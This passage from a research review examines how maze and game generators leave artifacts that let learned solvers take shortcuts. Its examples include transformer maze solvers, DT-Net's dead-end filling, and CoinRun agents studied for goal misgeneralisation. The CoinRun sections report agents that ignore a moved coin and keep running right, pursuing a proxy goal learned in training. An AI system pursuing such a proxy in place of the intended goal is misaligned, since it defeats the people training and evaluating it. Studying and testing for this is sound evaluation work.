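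These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs. When the researchers retrained the random-wall model from different initial weights, its score on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2 to 64.9 per cent, and its other scores changed by at most about four points.

### Swapped traces and reinforcement learning

*Beyond Semantics* mainly examined whether the content of a trace matters. The researchers trained more models on the same mazes but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a record of solving a different one. They also trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts new mazes from the generator that made its training mazes, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct routes.

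| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 91.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Wilson, swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5 | 99.3 | 81.9 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| Random walls, then reinforcement learning | 63.7 | 68.8 | 27.9 | 91.2 | 89.1 |
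| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 75.5 | 41.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as the others or better, although none of the traces they generated was a valid search of the maze being solved. A Wilson model trained without any traces solved only 10.0 per cent of Wilson mazes. Traces evidently help for some reason other than the search they record.

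The pattern of results across generators barely depends on the traces. Every Wilson model in the two tables does well on Kruskal mazes, worse on depth-first mazes, and very badly on random-wall mazes. After reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace Wilson model reached 99.5 per cent on new Wilson mazes but solved only four of the 1,000 random-wall mazes. An evaluator who tested it only on held-out seeds from Wilson's algorithm would conclude that it had mastered mazes of this size.

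### The scores on Kruskal and depth-first mazes

The Wilson model's score of 83.2 per cent on Kruskal mazes is weak evidence that it learned a general method, because the two kinds of maze are so alike that almost any strategy that works on one works on the other. The model scored 3.3 points higher on Kruskal mazes than on Wilson mazes. This difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is 1.7 points, or Kruskal mazes could be a little easier because their routes are slightly shorter.

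The fall to 54.0 per cent on depth-first mazes is more likely to reflect a shortcut. A model that favoured steps towards the goal, or that rejected a branch only if it reached a dead end within a few squares, would do worse on depth-first mazes than on Wilson mazes. But depth-first mazes also have longer solutions, which could lower the score even of a model that used no shortcut.

Another experiment in *Beyond Semantics* shows that accuracy can fall sharply on mazes with longer traces, even when the generator stays the same. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on new Wilson mazes grouped by trace length. It solved 67.8 per cent of the mazes within that range, 35.0 per cent of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2 per cent of those with 4,000 to 4,500.

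Length probably doesn't explain the whole depth-first drop. A perfect maze on this grid has 225 cells and 224 passages, or 449 open squares. Searching all of them produces almost 900 entries of five tokens each, so the longest possible trace is about 4,500 tokens. Suppose the main Wilson model were as sensitive to length as the model in this experiment. Length alone would then explain the 26-point drop only if about half of the depth-first mazes fell in the longest group, where A* explores nearly the whole maze. The main model is probably less sensitive than that, because its training set should have included some long traces.

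The random-wall model, which trained on neither Wilson nor depth-first mazes, scores 40.8 per cent on the former and 19.9 per cent on the latter. Its score drops by about half, and the Wilson model's by about a third. This suggests that depth-first mazes are harder for these transformers. Alternatively, both models may have learned the same shortcut, such as heading towards the goal, which helps in Wilson mazes and probably in random-wall mazes too.

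The study doesn't include a model trained on depth-first mazes, which would help to settle the matter. If such a model also scored about 54 per cent on depth-first mazes, the Wilson model would have no transfer gap. Results from other studies are a poor substitute because scores depend heavily on the training method. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on depth-first mazes of the same size, 15×15 cells. A model trained to predict only the next step solved 24.4 per cent of new mazes, while one trained to fill in missing steps anywhere along the route solved all of them. A fair comparison therefore needs the same training method for both generators.

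Nolte and colleagues also confirm that depth-first mazes have longer solutions than random-wall mazes on grids of equal size. They trained separate models for the two kinds and didn't test either model on the other kind, so their results don't measure transfer.

A larger model can learn to solve depth-first mazes from fine-tuning on Wilson mazes alone. *Beyond Semantics* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct search traces written in English. The model solved 100 per cent of new Wilson mazes and 99.3 per cent of depth-first mazes. When fine-tuned on the routes alone, it still solved 99.7 per cent of Wilson mazes but only 78.2 per cent of depth-first mazes. Writing out a correct search therefore removed almost all of the drop. This would fit either explanation, because the search both breaks a long problem into short steps and leaves less room for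 guessing which way to go. Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems, so its results don't show what the smaller transformer learned.

### Why the Wilson model fails on cave-like mazes

The Wilson model solved none of the drunkard's-walk or random-wall mazes. Greater difficulty can't explain this, because the random-wall model solved more than half of both kinds. *Performative Thinking*, a companion study by some of the same researchers, also tested the Wilson model on 100 bordered grids with no interior walls. The model solved five, although any route that heads for the goal is correct on these grids.

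The companion study, *Performative Thinking*, is mainly about the length of the traces. It concludes that trace length depends more on how far a problem is from the training data than on how hard it is, although people often treat a long trace from a language model as a sign that the problem required more thought. On new Wilson mazes, the model's traces got longer when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean that both put the mazes in exactly the same order). On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. On some of the empty grids, the model wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a route. An evaluator could therefore treat very long traces on easy problems as a warning that something about the input is unfamiliar, though the traces don't show what.

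Both cave-like generators make mazes that Wilson's algorithm cannot produce. The most obvious difference is that these mazes can contain loops, but the Wilson mazes also have at least two other regularities in their format, both caused by how the program places 15×15 cells on a 30×30 grid.

One feature shared by mazes from Wilson's, Kruskal's and depth-first algorithms is that cells occupy every other row and column, with passages or walls in between. A route that leaves a cell must cross a passage and enter the next cell before it can turn, so its steps come in pairs. A model could learn to write every move twice, which is harmless on these mazes but would quickly lead the route into a wall in a maze whose walls are placed at random.

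The other regularity is the number of walls. A perfect maze on this grid leaves 449 of the 900 squares open, so each of the 500,000 training problems listed exactly 451 walls. In training, the model therefore always began writing after the same number of tokens. Random-wall mazes have between 270 and 450 walls, so their lists are always shorter.

Varying each maze's offset on the grid prevents a model from relying on a fixed set of rows and columns, but it doesn't remove either regularity.

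Two small changes to the Wilson mazes would help distinguish these explanations. Opening one inner wall adds a loop without moving the cells. Filling in one dead end that is neither the start nor the goal changes the number of walls without adding a loop or affecting the route. If the score stayed near 80 per cent after both changes, neither a single loop nor a slightly different list would be enough to cause the failure, and the regular spacing of the cells would become the leading explanation.

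A maze solver can partly succeed outside its training support. The random-wall model solves 40.8 per cent of Wilson mazes, which have one wall too many to fall within that support. Its training mazes had varied densities, irregular turns and loops, so it had fewer fixed features to rely on. It remains far behind the Wilson model on Wilson mazes, however, so these results don't show that it learned a fully general method.

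Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes with correct traces raised its success rate from 14.5 to 53.4 per cent on drunkard's-walk mazes, but only from 0.2 to 6.0 per cent on random-wall mazes. The open caverns made by a drunkard's walk often allow a fairly direct route, which may be why training on corridors helped more on those mazes.

### Small mazes that start at a dead end

The transformers in *Beyond Semantics* were tested on mazes the same size as those they had trained on. Other researchers have tested whether networks trained on small mazes can solve large ones. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, made depth-first mazes for such networks as images of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 pixels. The network must mark every pixel on the route, and one wrong pixel makes the answer wrong. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the mazes in each training set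 were duplicates, and no training maze appeared in the test sets, so memorising mazes wouldn't have been enough.

Researchers still usually vary the size of the maze. *DART* (2026) trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. With ordinary training, the networks solved 99.9 per cent of 13×13 mazes. On a harder test with larger mazes, they solved 73.9 per cent on average, but the network from one training run solved nearly all of them, while the network from another levelled off at about 48 per cent. Networks trained on the same generator with the same procedure can therefore generalise very differently.

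*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* tested two networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, on mazes that differed from their training mazes in more than size. Other researchers had already trained both networks on 50,000 depth-first mazes of 9×9 pixels, which corresponds to 5×5 cells. Both apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run more steps on a larger maze. With enough repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze at every size up to 99×99 pixels. The largest mazes have 2,500 cells, 100 times as many as the training mazes. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes, but its accuracy declined beyond 59×59 pixels.

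In every training maze, the start was a dead end. Placing the start at random lowered DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes from 100 to 72 per cent, the drop mentioned earlier, and PI-Net's from 100 to 94 per cent. Some random starts are still dead ends, so DT-Net must fail on more than 28 per cent of the starts with more than one exit. Accuracy fell further with each additional exit.

This drop is good evidence that the networks rely on an artifact of start placement. The corridors come from the same algorithm, the mazes are the same size, and starting in the middle of a corridor usually shortens the route, if anything. Many of the errors were in the start cell or right beside it. A network trained only on dead-end starts never has to choose between exits on the first step, and DT-Net seems not to have learned how. The share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes, as expected if the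 problem lay at the start and not along the rest of the route.

Each test used 100 mazes, so the 72 per cent figure has a standard error of 4.5 points. The drop is more than six times that. PI-Net's six-point drop is less certain.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net also failed on mazes with loops, and the way it failed suggests that it had learned something like dead-end filling. This method fills in one dead end after another, apart from the start and the exit, until only the route remains. For example, suppose the start is A and the exit is C in this maze:

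```
A – B   C
    |   |
D – E – F
```

D is the only dead end apart from the start and the exit. Filling it leaves A–B–E–F–C, which is the route.

Dead-end filling works on any perfect maze because every side branch ends in a dead end, and the algorithm removes the branch from its tip back to the route. It can't remove the route because every cell between the start and the exit keeps two open sides. *The Confidence Shortcut* uses dead-end filling to decide the order in which a model should fill in the squares of a maze.

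Opening the wall between B and C makes A–B–C the shortest route, but it also creates a loop through B, C, F and E. None of these cells is a dead end, so the algorithm fills in only D and leaves the loop in its answer, however long it runs. DT-Net behaved the same way. Its accuracy fell quickly as the researchers opened more walls, its answers kept the loops, and running it for more than 30 repetitions didn't help.

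Dead-end filling would also explain how DT-Net handles very large mazes. The rule only requires checking the four sides of each cell, which a block of layers can do with input from a small neighbourhood. Longer branches take more repetitions, but the rule is the same in a maze of any size.

DT-Net's answers matched those of dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes, which varied in size and number of loops. Agreement on mazes without loops proves little, since every correct solver gives the same answer. The mazes with loops are more informative, because DT-Net gave the same wrong answers as dead-end filling. PI-Net's answers looked similar but often had pieces missing, so few matched exactly.

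Dead-end filling also works when the start has several exits, because it fills in the wrong branches as usual. DT-Net fails on many of these mazes, so it has learned a narrower method that gives the same results when the start is a dead end.

Dead-end filling correctly solves every perfect maze, so it counts as a shortcut only if the capability being tested includes mazes with loops. DT-Net's training data could not indicate whether the researchers meant to include such mazes, because dead-end filling and a more complex method that finds the shortest route in any maze would give the same answers on all 50,000 training mazes.

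*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* suggests that this may be a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The researchers wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the data. However, the data can't be the only influence, because a third network, IT-Net, was also trained on mazes without loops and handled loops better than DT-Net did.

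### Adding loops to the training mazes

The researchers then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some of the inner walls opened at random. Opening each wall with a probability of 1 per cent greatly improved DT-Net's accuracy across a range of sizes and numbers of loops. Even this small probability adds loops to many mazes. Each 9×9 maze has 5×5 cells and 16 inner walls, so the chance that at least one wall opens is $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15 per cent. Roughly one training maze in seven therefore contained a loop, and dead-end filling would have given the wrong answer on most of these.

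Most of the test mazes also contained loops, so the overall score was bound to improve somewhat. But the networks trained with more loops were worse at solving larger mazes. The DT-Net trained without loops still solved large loop-free mazes perfectly, but those trained on more varied mazes could not.

One possible explanation is that loops rule out the simple local method. When two routes lead to the exit, the network has to compare their lengths, so it must carry information about distance across the maze. A network trained only on mazes of 5×5 cells might do this in a way that works only for short distances. The researchers didn't identify what the new networks had learned. The networks' answers didn't consistently match any known algorithm, and their accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

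A good result on one kind of change therefore doesn't replace a test of another. A network that solves mazes 100 times as large as its training mazes has clearly learned more than a list of examples, but it can still fail when someone opens a single wall. Adding varied training data can fix one weakness and create another, so evaluators need to repeat the original tests afterwards.

Other researchers have since noticed the lack of loops. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), which is mainly about robots, adapted the same family of mazes and found that each had only one solution. The paper introduced a new generator whose mazes have several equally short routes, such as the two ways round a ring.

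### A solver that transferred well

Testing a solver on mazes from a different algorithm doesn't always lower its score. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a small network, with about 256,000 parameters, on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. The network repeatedly updates every square using information from elsewhere on the grid, and it learns which locations to use. It found a valid route in 98.6 per cent of new mazes from the same dataset and a shortest route in 94.2 per cent. Without further training, it found a valid route in all 1,000 test mazes made with a version of Prim's algorithm and a shortest route in 99.4 per cent of them.

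Spitznagel and Keuper call this robust transfer, and the result rules out any shortcut that would fail badly on Prim mazes. The higher score also shows that these mazes are easier for the network. The training mazes can have several equally short routes, while Prim's algorithm normally produces mazes with exactly one route, so a network that finds a valid route doesn't need to compare it with others. If Spitznagel and Keuper used the simplified version of the algorithm, the wrong branches are short and the route leads almost straight to the exit.

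The direction of the test also makes it easier, because a method that can handle mazes with several routes should also handle mazes with one, whereas DT-Net had to generalize from one route to several. Depth-first mazes, which have long detours, would be a harder test of the same network.

### Language and video models

Nobody outside the developer of a large general-purpose model knows which mazes were in its training data, but an evaluator can still check whether conclusions drawn from a benchmark depend on the benchmark's maze generator.

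*Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, first using its own mazes, which have randomly placed walls. It then repeated the tests on 150 mazes from the maze-dataset library, which have narrow corridors, dead ends and a single route. The four models that had failed a check on the rules of the maze failed again, scoring 25.3 to 36.0 per cent against a pass mark of 66.7. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking passed again, with 91.3 per cent. The repeat also used new artwork, so neither the walls nor the drawing style explains which models pass. But comparing only passes and fails is coarse, because a model could lose 20 points on the new mazes and still pass.

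Some models solve mazes by a method that should carry over to other generators. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes presented as images by converting each image to a text grid and searching it step by step. Such a search doesn't depend on how the maze was made. However, at its medium setting, the model solved only four of ten much harder mazes because the search exceeded its token limit.

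The same study shows that a low score can also be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 per cent of the mazes as images and 90 per cent when it received the correct text grid, so most of its failures came from misreading the picture. If an evaluator had tested it on images from two generators with different drawing styles, a gap between the scores might have reflected only how legible the images were.

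Video models solve a maze by generating a clip of something moving through it. Researchers have mostly varied the size, appearance or general type of maze. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one type and reported gains on others, as well as on harder levels and unfamiliar textures. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained models on easy mazes and found that reinforcement learning carried over to hard ones much better than imitation of example solutions. On regular mazes, the imitation-trained model's precision score fell from 40.1 per cent on the easy level to 6.0 per cent on the hard level, while the reinforcement-learning model's fell from 97.0 to 57.2 per cent. These falls don't measure a transfer gap, because a model trained on the hard mazes might also score lower on them.

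*Video models are in-context learners* (2026) turned plain depth-first mazes into realistic aerial pictures of hedge mazes, changing their appearance but not their corridors. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) used only Kruskal mazes of 3×3 cells. There are 192 perfect mazes of that size and 72 ways to choose a start and a different goal, so the generator can produce at most 13,824 problems, and a model could come close to memorising the whole task.

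A purpose-built maze can test one suspected shortcut directly. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) put the goal just beyond a lake next to the start, so that the correct route was a detour of four or five steps. The most common failure, at 55 per cent, was to go straight into the lake. The model could plan routes of that length, so length wasn't the obstacle. The result suggests a strong tendency to head for the goal, which could have come from mazes or from ordinary videos, where things usually move straight towards their destination.

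Mixing algorithms during training removes only the artifacts that the algorithms don't share. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) made its mazes with depth-first search, Prim's algorithm and Kruskal's algorithm, but always put the start and goal in opposite corners. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark for language models, mixes depth-first and Prim mazes and also uses opposite corners. It measures difficulty by the number of decision points, the density of dead ends and the length of the wrong branches. A model that has learned to head for the far corner would benefit in every maze from either paper, and adding more algorithms wouldn't expose this shortcut unless the goal also moved.

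## Game agents that learn where the generator puts the goal

If a maze benchmark always puts the goal in the same corner, a model can learn to go to that corner and ignore the goal. The clearest evidence that models do this comes from video games, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. An experimenter can move the goal without changing the rest of the level, so any change in the agent's behaviour is due to the goal's position.

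### How ProcGen builds its levels

Much of this evidence comes from ProcGen, the suite of 16 games introduced earlier. Cobbe and colleagues gave its generators as much freedom as they could, but each game's own construction method still leaves regularities in the levels.

| Game | How the generator builds a level | A regularity in every level |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Kruskal's algorithm, in sizes from 3×3 to 25×25, with cheese in a random spot | One route to the cheese |
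| Heist | Kruskal's algorithm, with locks and keys added at random | The level is a maze, and the gem is behind locks |
| Chaser | Kruskal's algorithm, then removing walls until no dead ends remain | The player never has to turn back |
| CaveFlyer, Jumper | Cellular automata, then removing paths that don't lead to the goal | Every path leads to the goal |
| Climber | Adding reachable platforms one after another | The last platform has a star |
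| CoinRun | A series of platform sections with obstacles | The coin is at the far right |

A cellular automaton starts with a random pattern of rock and open space and repeatedly updates each square according to its neighbours, which smooths the pattern into caves.

Three of the games generate their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, so a high score on them is no evidence that an agent can handle the long detours in mazes generated by depth-first search.

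In CaveFlyer and Jumper, an agent can learn that any passage is worth following, because the default generators remove the useless ones. ProcGen includes variants of both games that keep the useless passages, and an evaluator could use these variants as held-out generators. However, they exist to test memory and also have larger worlds, so a lower score could come from the useless passages or from the larger worlds.

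### What held-out levels can detect

ProcGen's standard test trains an agent on 500 levels of a game, or 200 at the easy setting, and tests it on the full range of levels, nearly all of them new. Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, and the gap between training and test scores shrank as the number grew. In many games, the training score also rose once the training set was large enough. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others.

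A small gap can be misleading, because in some games the agents did badly on both sets. Even when both scores are high, a CoinRun agent may be ignoring the coin and just running right, which works equally well on both sets because the coin is always at the far right.

ProcGen does include a kind of shortcut baseline. To set the bottom of each game's scale, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen. The CoinRun agent averaged 5 points. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns points, so the blind agent reached it in about half the levels. In Maze, the blind agent averaged 4 out of 10. When they combine results from different games, they rescale each score $R$ as

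$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the blind agent's score and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible score. An agent that collects the coin in 80 per cent of CoinRun levels gets (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

This removes the credit for anything an agent can do without looking, but an agent that watches for enemies and pits while ignoring the coin could still score close to 1.

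### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is older than the rest of ProcGen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The standard generator starts the character at the far left and puts the coin at the far right, and nobody added this artifact to mislead agents.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 standard levels and then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

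Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same behaviour after setting aside almost 100 million levels for training. With so many training levels, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. They also used a different learning algorithm and averaged their results over ten training seeds.

The coin, the right-hand end and the final wall always appear together in the training levels, so an agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the wall or just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to go right.

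The agent's network also has a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides training. Its predictions were highest near the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. One training run therefore produced two different shortcuts in the same network, and an evaluator who examined only the critic would have misidentified the one that controlled the agent's movements.

An earlier post by Koch, Langosco and colleagues describes "move right" as a reward proxy that consists of the agent's actions and corresponds to no object in the image. An agent can move right without recognising anything on the screen, so this rule is probably easier to learn than seeking the coin.

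Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, a case of goal misgeneralisation, from a loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. Each explanation assigns a probability to the path, averaged over many possible goals or rules. If the reward is low and

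$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

where the left side is the goal-based probability, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on paths that they constructed on a 20×20 grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. An evaluator will usually have to rely on a simpler check, such as whether the agent still reaches the end of the level.

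Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If an agent couldn't reach a coin on a high ledge, for example, its failure would show a lack of ability.

### How few moved coins change the outcome

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position in some levels. Randomizing its position in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

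Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to teach agents to seek it, even though the incentive to change was tiny. Suppose an agent always runs right, survives every obstacle, and touches a randomly placed coin 55 per cent of the time. It would miss the coin in only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9 per cent of the training levels.

Paren's transformers, by contrast, failed to learn a complex parity even though the easy features often gave the wrong answer. A coin is easy to see, so an agent needs only a small incentive to start using it. A little variation may therefore remove a shortcut when the intended feature is easy to detect, but help much less when detecting that feature requires a long calculation.

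Shah and colleagues instead trained agents on different ranges of coin positions and tested each agent on every range, which amounts to a cross-generator matrix. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could collect coins across the whole level, even though they had never trained on a coin near the start. In their training levels, running to the end was no longer a reliable way to touch the coin.

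A similar change worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, then let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. Even an imperfect rule about location saves an agent a lot of searching if the cheese is always nearby. How much a generator must vary the goal's location therefore depends on the game, and an evaluator can't assume that 2 or 20 per cent will be enough elsewhere.

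### A trained agent that barely beats running right

When the coin is moved, an agent can still collect it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more often than a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which collected it in 55.50 per cent.

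With so many levels, the difference of 3.6 points has a standard error of only 0.3, so it isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. The trained agent tries to avoid lava and monsters and the program doesn't, so the agent travels further and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole difference. They also watched the agent run past a coin and then jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall.

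A better baseline is the trained agent playing the same levels with the coin invisible. It is just as skilled at avoiding obstacles but cannot seek the coin. Shah and colleagues found that the agent's reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues used the same baseline, and their agents missed the coin slightly less often than expected from it, so some of those agents may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

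The best achievable score on these levels is also unclear. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method to retrain an agent to seek the coin, and it collected the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. If a capable coin-seeker can't do much better, the standard agent's score of 59 per cent is about 13 points below what is achievable, though it is 41 points below a perfect score.

### Artifacts that experimenters added

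ProcGen's standard Maze game puts the cheese in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues always put it in the corner to see what an agent would learn. They also designed two other tests, one using a different version of Maze and one called Keys and Chests, which they adapted from Heist.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
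| Maze with a line | A yellow line in a random spot | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy, but half the keys in the test levels were useless.

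These experiments show that agents will use such regularities when they exist, but not that any existing benchmark contains them. Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their own examples to produce the failure, which makes those examples poor evidence of how common it is. They suggest changing many of the features that stay fixed in training and counting how often the agent's goal turns out to be wrong. ProcGen would be a good place to start, since its appendix already lists many such features.

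Later researchers have often continued to add artifacts to their generators. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) puts the cheese in the top left corner in all but a chosen share of its mazes.

The yellow gem also shows how hard it is to identify a shortcut from one test. Agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's 64×64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they redrew both objects, simplified the mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

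Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the image's red channel or only its green channel. Agents that rely on the green channel will also go for a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape came mostly from an arbitrary choice between these channels.

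Changing only the training seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes, could change an agent's preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A result from one agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested preferences more broadly. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents were also fairly consistent. For about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would choose more often by giving each object a single score.

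Some of the agents trained on one goal and then on another. They still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the same is true of artifacts, an agent that learned a shortcut from one generator might keep it after further training on a better one. An evaluator should therefore ask about every generator used in training, including those used early on.

### Generated levels and human-designed levels

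*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on human-designed levels of four simple games based on arcade and console classics. Each game had five such levels, which the researchers studied before writing its generator.

The generators worked in different ways:

- *Zelda* carves a maze with Prim's algorithm, removes some walls, and puts the key and the door far from the player.
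- *Boulderdash* makes caves with a cellular automaton and scatters gems, enemies and an exit door.
- *Frogs* fills the rows between the start and the goal with roads, water or forest.
- *Solarfox* places gems in a half or a quarter of the map and copies the pattern to the rest.

The agents played a new level in every training episode. One group always trained at the highest difficulty, while for the other the difficulty rose with each win and fell with each loss. The table uses whichever group did better on the hardest generated levels and gives its average score as a percentage of the maximum.

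| Game | Hardest generated levels | Human-designed levels | Position of the human-designed levels on a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% | In two of three clusters |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% | In the only cluster |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% | All far outside the only cluster |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% | Four near a small cluster, one far outside |

To make the plots, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game at the highest difficulty and recorded the type of tile in each square. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the levels vary most, to reduce each level to two numbers. A clustering program grouped nearby points and marked isolated ones as outliers.

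The plots fit the results for Solarfox and Boulderdash. They also revealed that the Frogs generator never puts a river in the starting row, where the most distant human-designed level has one. But they don't explain why the agent fails on the other four Frogs levels, and Justesen and colleagues say the reason isn't clear. In Zelda, the human-designed levels look typical of the generator, but the agent scores less than half as much on them as on generated ones. Closeness on any two-axis plot is weak evidence that two levels require the same skills.

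The Solarfox result comes from a single training run, so it needs repeating. The lower scores in the other games could also mean that the human-designed levels are harder.

Zelda allows a fairer comparison, because Justesen and colleagues also trained agents on four of its human-designed levels and tested them on the fifth. These agents averaged 1.91 points on that level. After the same amount of training, agents trained on generated levels averaged −0.62 at fixed difficulty and 0.96 when the difficulty varied. On the hardest generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels did worse, scoring 2.37 points against 3.56 and 4.28 for the others. Training on four human-designed levels therefore prepared agents for the fifth better than training on a practically endless supply of generated ones. However, this result comes from only one test level, and 1.91 is a poor score when the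 maximum is 8.

Justesen and colleagues found that Solarfox agents trained with varying difficulty never progressed to the hardest levels. The agents spent much of their time near the starting point, probably because the generator places gems close to it in easy levels.

Human and generated levels remain easy to tell apart. *Human-Aligned Procedural Level Generation Reinforcement Learning via Text-Level-Sketch Shared Representation* (2025) compared them using an image model trained on ordinary pictures. The two formed separate clusters, and the human-designed levels were more varied. The comparison doesn't show whether an agent trained on one kind would fail on the other.

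### Recent tests that go beyond new seeds

Researchers still often change only the seed between training and testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 levels of each ProcGen game and tests them on later ones. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tests them on 500 levels with other seeds.

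In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) did a similar study with Super Mario Bros. They increased the number of generated training levels from 100 to 50,000 and tested the agents on 1,000 other levels from the same generator. The share of levels won rose from 9.1 to 64.8 per cent for agents rewarded only for progress and winning, and from 20.2 to 85.5 per cent for agents also rewarded for collecting coins and power-ups. For a third group, rewarded for killing enemies, it peaked at 82.3 per cent with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0 per cent with 50,000. All the agents had the same total training time, so those with more levels spent less time on each.

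These figures count a level as won if the agent succeeds in any of ten attempts. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of winning each attempt would win $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent, of the levels. The agents may therefore win a much smaller share of attempts than of levels.

Arimura and colleagues note that they varied the number of levels but didn't measure how diverse the levels were. Their results are good evidence that more levels reduce memorisation, but don't show whether the agents could play levels from another Mario generator. Running right would not count as a shortcut in Mario, since the aim is to reach the end of the level.

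Agents can also be tested on new games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers added four games to ProcGen's 16 for the final evaluation. Scores on these games, like those on any held-out task, can't reveal a shortcut in CoinRun.

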